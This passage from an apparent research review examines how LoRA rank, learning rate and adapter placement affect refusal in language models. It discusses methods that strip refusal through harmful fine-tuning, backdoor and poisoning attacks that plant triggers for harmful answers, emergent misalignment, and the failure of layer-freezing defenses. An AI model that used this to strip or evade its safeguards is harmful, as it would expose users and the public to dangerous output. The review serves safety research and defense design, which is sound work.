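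Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many dimensions are needed to control refusal. They call a behavior t-dimensionally steerable if control improves as the number of directions rises to t and further directions add little or nothing. The test covers both causing and suppressing the behavior, and an answer counts as a success only if it's coherent. They tried one, two, three and five dimensions on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, choosing the directions by three methods.

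A single direction was enough to steer safety refusal in both models. All three methods found such a direction in Qwen, and two of them did in Llama. This agrees with Arditi and colleagues' result, here in newer models, and with the 2025 finding that more than one direction can steer refusal.

Refusal in general contexts was much harder to control. The researchers instructed a model to refuse everything, then asked it questions such as how nuclear fission differs from fusion. Even five dimensions didn't control this refusal reliably. In Llama, using more than about three dimensions didn't make refusal easier to induce, and suppressing it failed in all four test settings. In Qwen, suppression changed the refusals but also made many answers incoherent. Directions taken from safety refusal had little effect on general refusal.

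The method may account for part of the gap, because the safety directions came from contrasting harmful with harmless requests, while the general ones came from contrasting refusing with helpful answers to the same harmless request. A model told to refuse everything is also following an instruction, which may involve different mechanisms from safety-trained refusal. And failure at five dimensions doesn't imply that six or ten would succeed, since the behavior may not fit any small set of directions. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) supports the broader point that dimensionality depends on the kind of refusal. It found that accounting for 80% of the variation in activations took substantially more components for mistaken refusals of harmless requests than for refusals of harmful ones.

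One direction is often enough to control refusal of harmful requests, even though many are available. Harmful requests are the relevant case for adapters and safety, but all of these experiments changed activations, whereas an adapter changes weights.

### Installing refusal at rank 1

In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) worked directly with adapters in reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. Training a model to reason this way often weakens its refusals, so developers may train it again on harmful requests paired with refusals. This second round tends to damage the model's reasoning, an effect researchers call the safety tax.

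The study used 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models and an 8-billion-parameter Llama, all trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Each model underwent refusal training twice, once with full fine-tuning for five passes over the data and once with rank-1 adapters on the MLP matrices for ten. To measure safety, the researchers used a classifier to judge the models' answers to two sets of harmful requests, one containing 310 questions. They measured reasoning on competition maths, science questions and programming.

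The rank-1 adapters made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, with smaller losses in reasoning. Reasoning stayed close to its original level, with small drops in a few cases, such as programming in the 14-billion-parameter model.

In the 14-billion-parameter model, full fine-tuning produced weight updates with a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers, while a rank-1 adapter's update has a stable rank of exactly 1. Both gave comparable refusal, so most of the directions in the full update can't have been necessary for it.

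The comparison of reasoning losses is weaker than the result about refusal because Xue and Mirzasoleiman used the same learning rate for LoRA and full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines found that LoRA's best rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning. The full fine-tuning steps may therefore have been too large, which could have increased both the reasoning loss and the number of directions in the update. This would not change the finding that rank-1 adapters were enough to install refusal.

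Xue and Mirzasoleiman also varied the rank of the MLP adapters in the 14-billion-parameter model. They saved each model after every training pass and compared the best combinations of safety and reasoning that each rank reached. Rank 1 had the best trade-off on the maths test and the best or nearly the best on the science questions.

The comparison looks reasonably fair. The researchers list a single value of α, 16. If they used it at every rank, their single learning rate suited all ranks under the rule derived by Chen and colleagues. But the maths test has only 30 problems, so small differences are hard to interpret, and rank 1's lead over other low ranks could be noise.

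A rank-1 adapter may only have to amplify an existing refusal mechanism rather than install a new one. Joad and colleagues cite earlier work showing that language models refuse some harmful requests even before any chat training, and that later training amplifies the mechanism behind those refusals. The training data also made the task easy, because the refusals all contained the same short thought about not answering the question. A more varied set of refusals might have needed more directions.

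### How refusal training shapes the geometry

In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) tested whether refusal occupies so few dimensions because refusals are uniform. The study used OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct, an open model with about one billion parameters, and focused on the first token of each refusal.

When a model trains on an example answer, the gradient at the last layer pushes its activation by an amount proportional to

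w_t − Σₖ pₖwₖ

where w_t is the output vector of the correct token, pₖ is the probability that the model currently gives to token k, and wₖ is that token's output vector. If every refusal starts with "I", every example pushes toward the same w_t. Unless the second term varies a lot between examples, the pushes nearly line up and have a low stable rank.

Labunets proves an exact formula for how repetition affects the training targets themselves. The formula uses a matrix with one row per training answer and one column per vocabulary token, where a 1 in each row marks the answer's first token. The stable rank of this matrix is 1/f, where f is the share of answers that begin with the most common token. If 80% of refusals begin with "I", the stable rank is 1.25. If refusals are split equally among sixteen first tokens, it is 16.

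This diversity could disappear during backpropagation, so Labunets measured it. The first experiment paired 80 harmful prompts with refusals whose openings came from a pool of 1 to 16. A larger pool generally raised the stable rank of the gradients, both at the last layer and at layer 7, where the refusal direction has a strong effect. The stable rank at layer 7 was about 2.3 times that at the last layer.

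A second experiment trained the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings for the refusals. Training stopped at the first checkpoint where the model refused at least 60% of the questions, so that the models could be compared at similar refusal rates. With more varied openings, the activations associated with refusal had a higher stable rank, meaning they were spread across more directions, and suppressing a single direction removed less of the refusal.

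The evidence comes from one small model family and a few dozen English prompts at a time. The theory covers only the first token under supervised training, not reinforcement learning. Labunets tested only the suppression of a single direction, and doubts that varied refusals would be a complete defense. An adapter isn't limited to one direction, so a model that resists this kind of suppression might lose refusal just as easily in fine-tuning.

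If the result holds in larger models, though, the number of dimensions refusal occupies depends partly on how developers write their training data. OpenAI's newer training for GPT-5, which rewards safe partial answers, might spread refusal across more dimensions than training on stock refusals does. None of these studies measured a model trained that way.

### From activation directions to weight changes

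The algebra of a rank-1 adapter is close to that of steering, the practice of adding a direction to a model's activations. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so the adapted layer computes

W'x = Wx + α(a·x)b

The adapter always moves the output along b, by an amount that depends on how well the input x matches a. Steering adds the same vector for every input. *Why Steering Works* (2026) therefore treats the two as variants of one operation, adding a change to the activations, that differ only in how they generate the change.

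In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used this connection to repair models that had lost refusal. Their method uses the original model's refusal direction to build a rank-one change, which it adds to a weight matrix. They prove that the new output is h + βr, where h is the old output, r is the refusal direction and β depends on the input. They designed β to be large for harmful requests and near zero for others.

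A preliminary test used a simpler version, which changed the attention output and MLP projections of a single layer in a medical version of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The success rate of an automated attack fell from 31% to 4%. The model refused all the plain harmful requests in the test both before and after the change. Of the two remaining measures, one improved from 18.4% to 10.8% and the other worsened slightly, from 1.4% to 2.8%. So a rank-one change to a single layer can noticeably strengthen refusal.

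A rank-1 adapter usually covers many layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with seven adaptable matrices each, so rank-1 adapters on all of them can make 224 separate one-direction changes. Zeng and Lee's result that ranks add up with depth applies here, at least loosely. Even if refusal depended on five directions or had several backup mechanisms, a nominally rank-1 adapter would probably have enough total rank to affect them all.

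This is the main reason to doubt that rank limits the loss of refusal. If rank 1 is enough to remove refusal, then cutting an adapter from rank 64 to rank 8 doesn't prevent it from doing so. However, the argument has gaps.

A rank-1 change in the weights isn't always a one-direction change in the activations. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives an equivalence between the two that holds only to first order, meaning for small changes. It also finds that they differ fundamentally when the MLP's internal features don't behave like an identity map, which passes its input through unchanged. For instance, the gate multiplies a change to an MLP's up projection and the down projection then mixes the result, so the change can move the word vector in different directions for different inputs. The success of rank-1 MLP adapters at installing refusal therefore shows that rank 1 was enough,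 but it doesn't prove that refusal is one-dimensional.

The geometry of refusal also changes during training. *RefusalGuard* tracked the refusal cone of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct during fine-tuning on a few harmful examples. Harmful requests activated the original cone less and less, and the cone rotated away from its starting position. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports that the refusal direction also drifts during ordinary instruction tuning, and identifies this drift as a main cause of the safety loss. A direction measured before fine-tuning may therefore be a poor predictor of what an adapter will change.

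The drift may be modest after benign fine-tuning. In the medical Llama model, Chhabra and colleagues got better results with the original model's refusal direction than with one measured in the fine-tuned model. The newly measured direction cut the automated attack's success only from 31% to 25%. The layer where refusal was easiest to control had shifted, but the original direction still worked at the new layer. *RefusalGuard* recorded its drift under harmful training, which works directly against refusal, so the two findings are compatible.

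A more serious gap is that training may not make an adapter do everything it can do. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained their adapters on refusals, so every example pushed toward the result they measured. The argument that minimal rank suffices is therefore strongest for deliberate removal, where training targets refusal just as directly. In benign fine-tuning, training might use a rank-1 adapter's one direction per matrix for the task instead of for removing refusal.

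A random 16-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space captures on average 16/4,096, or 0.4%, of the squared length of any given direction. At 256 dimensions the figure is about 6%. If benign updates pointed in random directions, higher-rank adapters would affect refusal more, but adapters of ordinary rank would barely affect it. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Cao and colleagues, whose rank-16 adapters often weakened refusal after training on harmless data. Task updates probably affect refusal more often than chance would predict, so their overlap with safety in the weights matters at least as much as their rank.

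Even if a small adapter has enough rank to remove refusal, a larger one could disturb backup mechanisms that the small one leaves alone, or remove the same amount of refusal with less training. The size of the update also matters, since a rank-1 update with a tiny multiplier may have the right direction and still do nothing. Telling these possibilities apart requires training adapters of different ranks and measuring how much refusal the model loses with each.

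## Does a higher rank remove more refusal?

A higher rank probably removes slightly more refusal, at least when the training data include harmful examples, but the learning rate matters far more. Few experiments compare how adapters of different ranks affect a chat model's refusal of harmful requests. More of them measure some other unwanted change, such as a hidden backdoor or toxic answers, and some of these find a larger change at higher rank while others find a smaller one.

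### Rank against learning rate

The most direct comparison is in an appendix to *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which introduces PATCHER, a method for making refusal survive later training. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, to refuse harmful requests, then tried to remove that refusal by fine-tuning the model on a mixture of maths problems and harmful examples. The harmful-response rates below are for the baseline model, which had ordinary refusal training and no special defense, and are averaged over three sets of harmful requests.

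| Learning rate | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 1.3% | 8.9% | 51.1% |
| Five times higher | 67.5% | 73.9% | 79.9% |

Quadrupling the rank added 7.6 points at the lower learning rate and 6.4 points at the higher one. Raising the learning rate fivefold added about 65 points at either rank. Full fine-tuning weakened refusal even more, but its comparison with LoRA calls for caution because the two methods work best at different learning rates and were tested here at the same one.

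The researchers repeated the test on models protected with PATCHER or one of two older defenses. In every case, models fine-tuned at rank 128 gave harmful answers more often than those at rank 32, by between 2.2 and 34.5 percentage points. The largest gap was in a model protected by Vaccine, a defense that trains the model to tolerate shifts in its internal activations. At the lower learning rate, its harmful-response rate was 16.5% at rank 32 and 51.0% at rank 128. Including the baseline, the rate was higher at rank 128 in all eight comparisons. The comparisons share training data and test requests, so they aren't independent, but noise alone probably wouldn't produce such a consistent result.

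Raising the rank from 32 to 128 barely changed accuracy on the maths task. At the lower learning rate, the baseline model solved 16.0% of the problems at both ranks. At the higher learning rate, it solved 9.0% at rank 32 and 10.4% at rank 128. The Vaccine model's accuracy fell slightly as the rank rose, from 29.1% to 27.1%, while its harmful answers tripled. A developer who chose settings by maths accuracy would therefore have had no reason to prefer rank 128. For the baseline model, they would have chosen the lower learning rate, which also preserved far more refusal.

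Two ranks are too few to show the shape of a trend, and the study doesn't report how much these figures vary between runs. The judge model also makes mistakes. When a person checked a sample of answers from another part of the study, 19% to 26% of those the judge had flagged were harmless. These errors matter little for a rate of 67.5% but more for one of 1.3%.

### What else changes when the rank changes

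Whether those 7.6 points come from the rank (r) itself depends on the adapters' α, which the study doesn't report. (The α in its equations is an unrelated constant.) By Chen and colleagues' rule, the effect of a training step grows like ηmr or η²mrn, where η is the learning rate, m is α/r and n is the matrix width.

If the researchers kept α fixed, m fell to a quarter as the rank quadrupled, so mr stayed the same. The steps were then equally large at both ranks, and the extra harm is a real effect of rank. If they set α in proportion to the rank, as many people do, mr quadrupled. That is equivalent to quadrupling the learning rate under ηmr, or doubling it under η²mrn. A fivefold increase in the learning rate raised the baseline from 1.3% to 67.5%, so a doubling might well raise it to 8.9% even if capacity had no effect.

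Training length can also hide or exaggerate the effect of rank. Two adapters of different ranks may learn similarly until the smaller one runs out of capacity, and the number of harmful answers can rise and then fall during a single run.

Side effects can also keep growing after the model has finished learning the task. Feng and colleagues trained student models for 40 passes over the same 10,000 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats. Within a few passes, the students had stopped improving on new sequences, but their preference for cats kept rising slowly. Two adapters with the same task score could therefore have quite different side effects if one had trained longer.

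### Harmless training data

There is much less evidence about the effect of rank in benign fine-tuning. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained four chat models with one to eight billion parameters on five harmless datasets, using ranks 16 and 64 and placing adapters either on the query and value matrices or on all the linear layers. Their main results average over these settings, so they don't isolate the effect of rank.

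The average scores still loosely limit how much damage a higher rank could have done. On the four tasks with checkable answers, both eight-billion-parameter models were about as safe after five passes through the training data as before. Qwen3-4B, which started out giving many harmful answers, became safer, and only the smallest Llama became less safe on average. Rank 64 therefore can't have done great lasting damage to the eight-billion-parameter models or Qwen3-4B unless rank 16 made them noticeably safer than before training. But some of the scores are unreliable, because models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered safety questions with a single letter, and the safety classifier flagged many of these answers as unsafe.

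The closest thing to a test of different ranks on harmless data comes from text-to-image models. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) took versions of Stable Diffusion that had been trained to suppress content such as nudity and violence, fine-tuned them on harmless images, and measured how many unsafe images they then produced. At ranks 4, 8 and 16, the loss of safety grew with the rank. LoRA also preserved safety better than full fine-tuning for most of the stronger safety methods, which fits the same trend. Models with weak protection lost it under either kind of training.

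This result concerns suppressed content in an image model rather than refusal. When asked for such content, the model draws something else, because its safety training has weakened or redirected the link between certain words and certain pictures. Restoring that link may require relearning visual detail, which plausibly takes more capacity than removing refusal from a language model. Still, the training data were harmless and the damage was accidental, so this experiment is closer than the PATCHER experiment to the case of a firm fine-tuning a chat model for customer service.

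### Hidden preferences spread more at low rank

Feng and colleagues found the opposite trend when they tuned the learning rate at every rank. After training on 25,800 number sequences, the cat was the favorite animal in 87% of a rank-1 student's answers, compared with 3% after full fine-tuning. Preferences for owls, dogs and dolphins also weakened as the rank rose.

They also tested two related ways of passing on a preference. In one, the teacher answers ordinary instructions and a filter removes every answer that refers to the thing the teacher favors. In the other, the student trains on pairs of better and worse answers chosen from an existing collection because they fit the preference. Wherever the preference transferred at all, students trained with low-rank adapters again picked it up more strongly than fully fine-tuned students. The differences between adapter ranks were smaller than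 with the number sequences, and almost absent for some preferences.

A further experiment suggests that the preference doesn't depend on the small number of directions. With only 10,000 examples, a rank-256 student barely acquired the preference. When Feng and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the adapter's weights small, the same student acquired it at least about as strongly as a rank-8 student without the penalty. Low rank therefore seems to be one of several ways to restrain the update. Feng and colleagues suggest that restraint favors simple solutions, and that a liking for cats is a simple change that helps fit the teacher's data. More data had a similar effect, and with 500,000 examples even a fully fine-tuned student acquired the preference strongly.

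Loss of refusal might behave this way, in which case cutting the rank could make it worse. Every request in ordinary instruction data gets an answer, so a general tendency to answer would fit the data, and the geometry of refusal suggests that such a tendency is a simple change. But the number sequences came from a model that had been instructed to love cats, whereas the people who wrote the school maths problems had no instruction to stop refusing. The maths and medical data that Cao and colleagues used also paired questions with answers, yet mostly left refusal intact.

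In a toy experiment with images of handwritten digits, Feng and colleagues found that transfer peaked at ranks between 8 and 64 and weakened on either side. They don't claim that a lower rank always improves transfer, and they suspect that the rank at which a trait spreads most easily depends on how complicated the trait is.

### Poisoned data

Poisoning means tampering with the examples a model learns from. In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared two forms of it. In untargeted poisoning, the attacker gives some examples random wrong labels to lower the model's accuracy. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a trigger, and the model behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input.

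Their theory starts from how much a training step on one example changes the model's output on another. Let x and x′ be the vectors that two examples send into a layer. Under full fine-tuning, the layer's contribution to this influence is proportional to x·x′. In LoRA, B starts at zero, so at first only B's entries affect the output, and they receive the input after A has compressed it. The influence becomes

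(Ax)·(Ax′) = xᵀAᵀAx′

For a layer with n inputs, AᵀA has n eigenvalues, which measure its strength along n independent directions. At most r of them are above zero. The nonzero ones average n times the variance of A's starting values. That variance is usually 1/(3n), so the average is 1/3. At the start of training, an adapter therefore responds only to r random directions, at about a third of the strength of full fine-tuning.

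Liang and colleagues argue that a low-rank adapter should resist backdoors better than a high-rank one, but wrong labels less well, because it can change the model in fewer directions. A backdoor requires the model to learn a separate rule for inputs with the trigger while leaving its normal behavior alone, and fewer directions leave less room for that rule. Wrong labels do the most damage when they act on the same directions as correct ones, and a low-rank adapter has less room to keep the two apart.

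Tests on BERT-large, an older text classifier, supported this at ranks from 4 to 512. On a movie-review task, wrong labels hurt accuracy much more below rank 16 than above it. Backdoors worked better as the rank rose. Accuracy on clean data was stable across the ranks.

But Liang and colleagues trained the high-rank adapters at a tenth of the learning rate they used for the low-rank ones. A lower rate makes a model slower to memorize wrong labels, so it could explain part of the high-rank adapters' advantage there. It is less likely to explain the backdoor result, since smaller steps should make a trigger harder to learn. The theory also leaves out the multiplier α/r, assumes extremely wide layers, and treats the influence of examples on each other as constant throughout training. It predicts that the variance of A's starting values should affect resistance to wrong labels, but that variance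 made little difference in the experiments.

One of their supplementary tests concerns refusal, though it didn't vary the rank. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on data with one of three backdoors, each meant to make the model answer harmful requests when a trigger appeared. The backdoors succeeded 85% to 89% of the time with LoRA and 87% to 93% of the time with full fine-tuning, with gaps of 2, 4 and 6 points. All six rates are multiples of 1/99, so the test set probably had 99 requests, and the gaps probably amount to two, four and six answers.

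*Poison with Style* (2026) found a similar trend in a model that writes code. In one test, after training on poisoned examples, the model produced insecure code 53.5% of the time at rank 4 and 64.3% at rank 32. The paper's explanation is that higher ranks come closer to full fine-tuning and can capture more complicated patterns. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) suggests that a change to training can largely override such an effect. It proposes a modified form of LoRA for removing backdoors. In tests on RoBERTa, another old classifier, backdoor success stayed low across a broad range of ranks with α fixed at 16.

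Writing insecure code and giving a wrong movie rating are not failures to refuse. A backdoor is also more complicated than a general loss of refusal, because the model has to behave differently depending on whether the trigger is present. The backdoor results and the hidden-preference results are compatible if complicated changes need more capacity and simple ones don't. In that case, loss of refusal would probably be one of the simpler changes.

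### Emergent misalignment at rank 1

Emergent misalignment is a broad change in a model's behavior after training on a narrow kind of bad example. A model that learns to write insecure code, for instance, may start giving hostile or dangerous answers to unrelated questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) builds on earlier work that produced this effect with a single rank-1 adapter. Rao, Gong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in three stages that alternated between risky and sound financial advice, starting with either one. At intervals they asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and a judge model scored the answers.

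Misalignment jumped in much the same way with one rank-1 adapter as with rank-32 adapters on all the target matrices. This is weaker evidence that capacity hardly matters than it appears, because the two setups differed in much more than rank. The rank-1 adapter had an α of 256 and the rank-32 adapters an α of 64, so the nominal multiplier α/r was 256 at rank 1 and 2 at rank 32, a 128-fold difference. The rank-1 run also used twice the learning rate. Under Chen and colleagues' expressions, these values mean that each training step changed the output of an adapted matrix 8 to 16 times as much at rank 1 as at rank 32. The rank-32 adapters, however, covered many more matrices.

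Even the factor of 128 depends on the version of LoRA. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), another study of emergent misalignment, also used rank 32 and an α of 64, but with rank-stabilized LoRA, which divides α by the square root of the rank and so gave a multiplier of about 11.3. If Rao and colleagues had used that variant, their two multipliers would have differed about 23-fold. The strength of the updates can therefore differ greatly between two studies that report the same rank and α.

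The comparison shows that a rank-1 adapter with a large multiplier can change a model's behavior broadly, but not that it removes refusal. Rao and colleagues also tested a standard set of harmful requests and saw no strong signal. They concluded that emergent misalignment mostly means harmful answers to harmless questions, and that the model's response to harmful questions stays largely the same. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* excludes refusals from the total used to calculate its misalignment rate, so that rate wouldn't reflect a change in how often the model refuses.

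### Adapters that make a model safer

Training a model to correct its bad behavior indirectly tests whether a low-rank adapter can remove refusal. If a low-rank adapter can't change a model's existing behavior much, it should correct bad behavior poorly and leave refusal mostly intact.

In *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs*, Das, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, both now very old models, to replace toxic or stereotyped completions with neutral ones. They used ranks from 2 to 64. The low-rank models kept most of the original toxic behavior, while full fine-tuning removed most of it. On one prompt that the researchers examined closely, OPT-1.3B fine-tuned at rank 2 predicted the same words as the original model, with similar confidence.

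Xue and Mirzasoleiman, however, found that rank-1 adapters were enough to teach a model to refuse. The low-rank adapters in the toxicity study may have needed a higher learning rate or more training, or replacing many different stereotyped completions may require more varied changes than learning to decline. In either case, low rank doesn't in general prevent fine-tuning from changing a model's habits.

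A large adapter may still use its extra capacity. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) describes safety training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at ranks 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, and at each rank the update spread over as many directions as the rank allowed. A higher-rank adapter can therefore change parts of the weights that a smaller one leaves alone, even when both are learning the same thing. This doesn't mean that safety needs 20 directions, since the rank-4 adapter used only four and the count includes very weak directions.

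### The comparisons side by side

Only the first three rows of this table concern refusal, and the third is about adding it. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Study and model | Ranks | Settings across ranks | Training data | Safety as rank rises | Task as rank rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*: Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32, 128 | Same learning rate, α not reported | Maths mixed with harmful examples | Harmful answers rise by 6 to 8 points in the baseline | Almost no change |
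| Vishnubhotla and colleagues: four Llama and Qwen chat models | 16, 64 | Main results average over rank and placement | Harmless | – | – |
| Xue and Mirzasoleiman: 14B reasoning model | 1 and higher | Same learning rate | Refusals | Rank 1 is enough | Rank 1 is best or close to it |
| Alam and colleagues: Stable Diffusion | 4, 8, 16 | Fixed compute budget | Harmless images | More unsafe images | – |
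| Feng and colleagues: Qwen2.5-7B | 1 to 256 | Learning rate tuned at each rank, α = r | Number sequences | Hidden preference weakens, or stays level with much more data | – |
| Liang and colleagues: BERT-large | 4 to 512 | Learning rate ten times lower at high ranks | Poisoned text labels | Backdoors work better, wrong labels do less damage | Stable on clean data |
| *Poison with Style*: code model | 4 to 32 | Standard settings of a training library | Poisoned code | Insecure code rises from 53.5% to 64.3% | – |
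| *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*: RoBERTa | Broad range | α fixed at 16, with a defense | Movie reviews | Backdoor success stays low | Accuracy stays high |
| Rao and colleagues: Qwen2.5-14B | 1, 32 | α, learning rate and placement all differ | Financial advice | Similar misalignment | – |
| Das and colleagues: Llama-2-7B, OPT-1.3B | 2 to 64 | Same data | Non-toxic completions | Toxic completions become rarer | – |

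Most studies that found more harm at higher ranks did not tune their settings separately for each rank. The one study that tuned the learning rate at every rank found that harm decreased as rank increased. The studies also measured different things, so this contrast should be read cautiously, but it is what one would expect if part of the apparent rank effect is due to step size.

### Monotonic, small or absent?

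When someone deliberately removes refusal, a higher rank probably removes somewhat more of it under shared settings. The effect is modest compared with that of the learning rate, at least in an ordinarily trained model. Limiting the rank would be a weak safeguard, because someone who wants to remove refusal can also choose the learning rate, and at the higher learning rate in the PATCHER study, the rank-32 adapter removed most of the refusal that the rank-128 adapter did. Two ranks are too few to show that the effect is monotonic, and if α grew along with the rank, the effect of capacity itself could be close to zero.

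It is still unclear whether a higher rank removes more or less refusal in benign fine-tuning. The results from image models suggest that harm grows with rank, and those on hidden preferences suggest that it could shrink, but neither measures refusal. The averages from Vishnubhotla and colleagues make a large, lasting effect between ranks 16 and 64 look unlikely for most of the models they tried, though they can't rule out a small effect in either direction. Lowering an adapter's rank without losing accuracy saves memory, but there is no good reason yet to expect it to make the model safer.

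A convincing test would train one chat model on harmless data at perhaps six ranks between 1 and 256, with the adapters on the same matrices each time. It would report α, choose the learning rate at each rank by task accuracy alone, compare the models at equal accuracy, and repeat each run with several random seeds. Rao and colleagues found that a single rank-1 adapter had about as much effect as rank-32 adapters spread across the model, but they changed rank and placement together, so their result does not isolate the effect of rank.

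## Does it matter where in the network the adapter sits?

The adapter's placement affects how cleanly training can add refusal to a model, and freezing the right layers can limit the damage from a few stray harmful examples. But no placement that researchers have tried reliably protects refusal, and nobody seems to have compared placements at equal task performance.

### Where refusal is easiest to add

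Xue and Mirzasoleiman, who used rank-1 adapters to teach reasoning models to refuse, also varied the adapters' placement in their 14-billion-parameter model. They judged each placement by the best combinations of safety and reasoning it reached. Adapters on the MLP matrices alone did about as well as adapters on both the MLP and attention matrices. Within the MLP, adapters on only the up projection generally matched adapters on all three matrices, and beat them on two programming tests. Adapters on only the gate or only the down projection did worse.

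Capacity can't explain this difference. All three matrices connect the same two widths, so a rank-1 adapter has the same number of parameters on any of them. Xue and Mirzasoleiman do not identify the cause. It may help that the gate multiplies the up projection's output, so changing that projection has little effect on inputs for which the gate is nearly closed. An adapter on the up projection might therefore change how the model responds to harmful requests with little effect on its maths.

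They then put up-projection adapters on 16 of the model's 48 layers at a time. Adapters on layers 17 to 32 did as well as adapters on all 48 on maths and science questions, and slightly worse on programming. Adapters on layers 5 to 20 or 25 to 40 did noticeably worse on every test. The middle block shares four layers with the early one and eight with the late one, so the result shows only roughly where adapters work best.

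These experiments show where to add refusal, which is only indirect evidence about where task training weakens it. A placement can do badly in them because refusal is hard to add there or because changes there damage reasoning. In benign fine-tuning, refusal weakens only as a side effect. To refuse, a model has to recognize that a request is harmful, carry that information to the point where its answer begins, and turn it into a refusal. Task training could disrupt any of these steps, including one that happens where adding refusal works poorly.

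Xue and Mirzasoleiman warn against confusing their setting with fine-tuning an already safe model on a task. They ran these placement tests on only one model and left separate tests of the attention matrices to future work.

### Attention adapters and the depth of the damage

Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the MLP matrices have no adapters. Cao and colleagues put adapters only on the attention matrices and trained on harmless data, and 66 of their 120 LoRA runs raised compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 percentage points. They didn't test MLP-only adapters, so it is unclear whether those would preserve refusal better or worse.

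They also looked for the depth at which the damage appears. On each original model, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the activations at one layer to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They applied the probe unchanged to the fine-tuned models. It separated the two groups as well as before at the last word of the request in every model. But at the last position before the answer begins, models that had lost refusal kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% for models that hadn't.

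This gap first appeared between 30% and 69% of the way through the network, depending on the model, and was widest in the last third of the layers. So the fine-tuned models still represent the request as harmful, but less of that information reaches the point where they start to answer. The weight changes that cause the gap may be in earlier layers than the ones where it appears, because each layer works on the output of earlier ones.

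Vishnubhotla and colleagues did vary placement on harmless data, but their averaged results don't show its effect.

### Freezing the "safety layers"

If a few layers were responsible for refusal, a developer could freeze them and train the rest. In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied several chat models and identified in each a small block of neighboring layers, near the middle, that is crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. To locate the block, they compared how the vectors for different requests change from layer to layer. They also scaled the weights of candidate layers and measured how often the model wrongly refused harmless requests. Fine-tuning with these layers frozen preserved much more safety than full fine-tuning did, with similar task performance.

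Freezing any layers also reduces how much of the model can change, so a fair test needs a control that freezes the same number of layers elsewhere. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) included such a control in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They first trained six chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on harmful examples until the models stopped refusing. To find the layers involved, they copied the original model's internal state at one layer into the damaged model at every step of its answer. Refusal returned abruptly at a certain depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, copying the state at layer 12 restored refusal for at most 5% of harmful requests, while copying it at layer 15 restored refusal for 77% to 91%.

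They then froze every layer up to about this depth and repeated the harmful training. Refusal still fell to nearly zero in all six models, as it did when they froze the same number of layers at the other end of the network. They also tested the blocks that Li and colleagues had published for four models. Refusal fell from over 90% to between 0% and 19%, and none of the blocks clearly preserved more refusal than a control block of the same size.

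Freezing layers 0 to 17 of Llama-3.1-8B moved the damage to later layers. Copying the original state then restored refusal only from layer 27 or 28 onward, whereas unrestricted training had disrupted refusal by layer 15. This is a general problem with protecting the layers where a behavior seems to be located, since training can disrupt the behavior elsewhere. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier study of factual knowledge in which the layer that appeared to hold a fact wasn't the best one to edit.

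In all six models, freezing the lower layers still reduced the number of answers that a safety classifier flagged as unsafe, while freezing the control block made almost no difference. In OLMo-2-13B, the unsafe share fell from around 90% to between 23% and 63%. Many of the remaining answers neither refused in standard wording nor gave any help, but restated the request and added that it was illegal or unethical. The freeze therefore partly succeeded in reducing harmful answers, although it would look like a complete failure if only refusals were counted.

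The two results on freezing are compatible because Li and colleagues tested their method on ordinary instruction data and on backdoors, while Lee and colleagues trained directly against refusal. Freezing a block may be enough to preserve refusal when the training data puts little pressure on the unfrozen weights to remove it.

### A few harmful examples in ordinary data

Firms that fine-tune on customer data may accidentally include harmful examples. Lee and colleagues simulated this by training Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples, five of them harmful and the rest ordinary instructions. They measured task performance by log loss on reference answers the model hadn't seen.

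| Layers trained | Harmful requests refused | Task loss |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 92–96% | 1.94 |
| All 32 | 0–10% | 1.44–1.53 |
| Upper 14 (18 to 31) | 74–92% | 1.52–1.56 |
| Lower 14 (0 to 13) | 2–6% | 1.35–1.37 |

Training adapters in only the upper 14 layers kept most of the refusal behavior and lost only a little of the task improvement. Training them in only the lower 14 layers improved task performance the most but removed nearly all refusal. Since both versions adapted the same number of layers, the difference must come from the adapters' position.

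Freezing the lower layers protects refusal behavior only when few of the training examples are harmful. When 15 of the 100 examples were harmful, the model with frozen lower layers refused only 8% to 14% of harmful requests. The method therefore suits a developer who expects the data to be nearly clean, but it wouldn't stop someone who can choose the data from removing the refusals.

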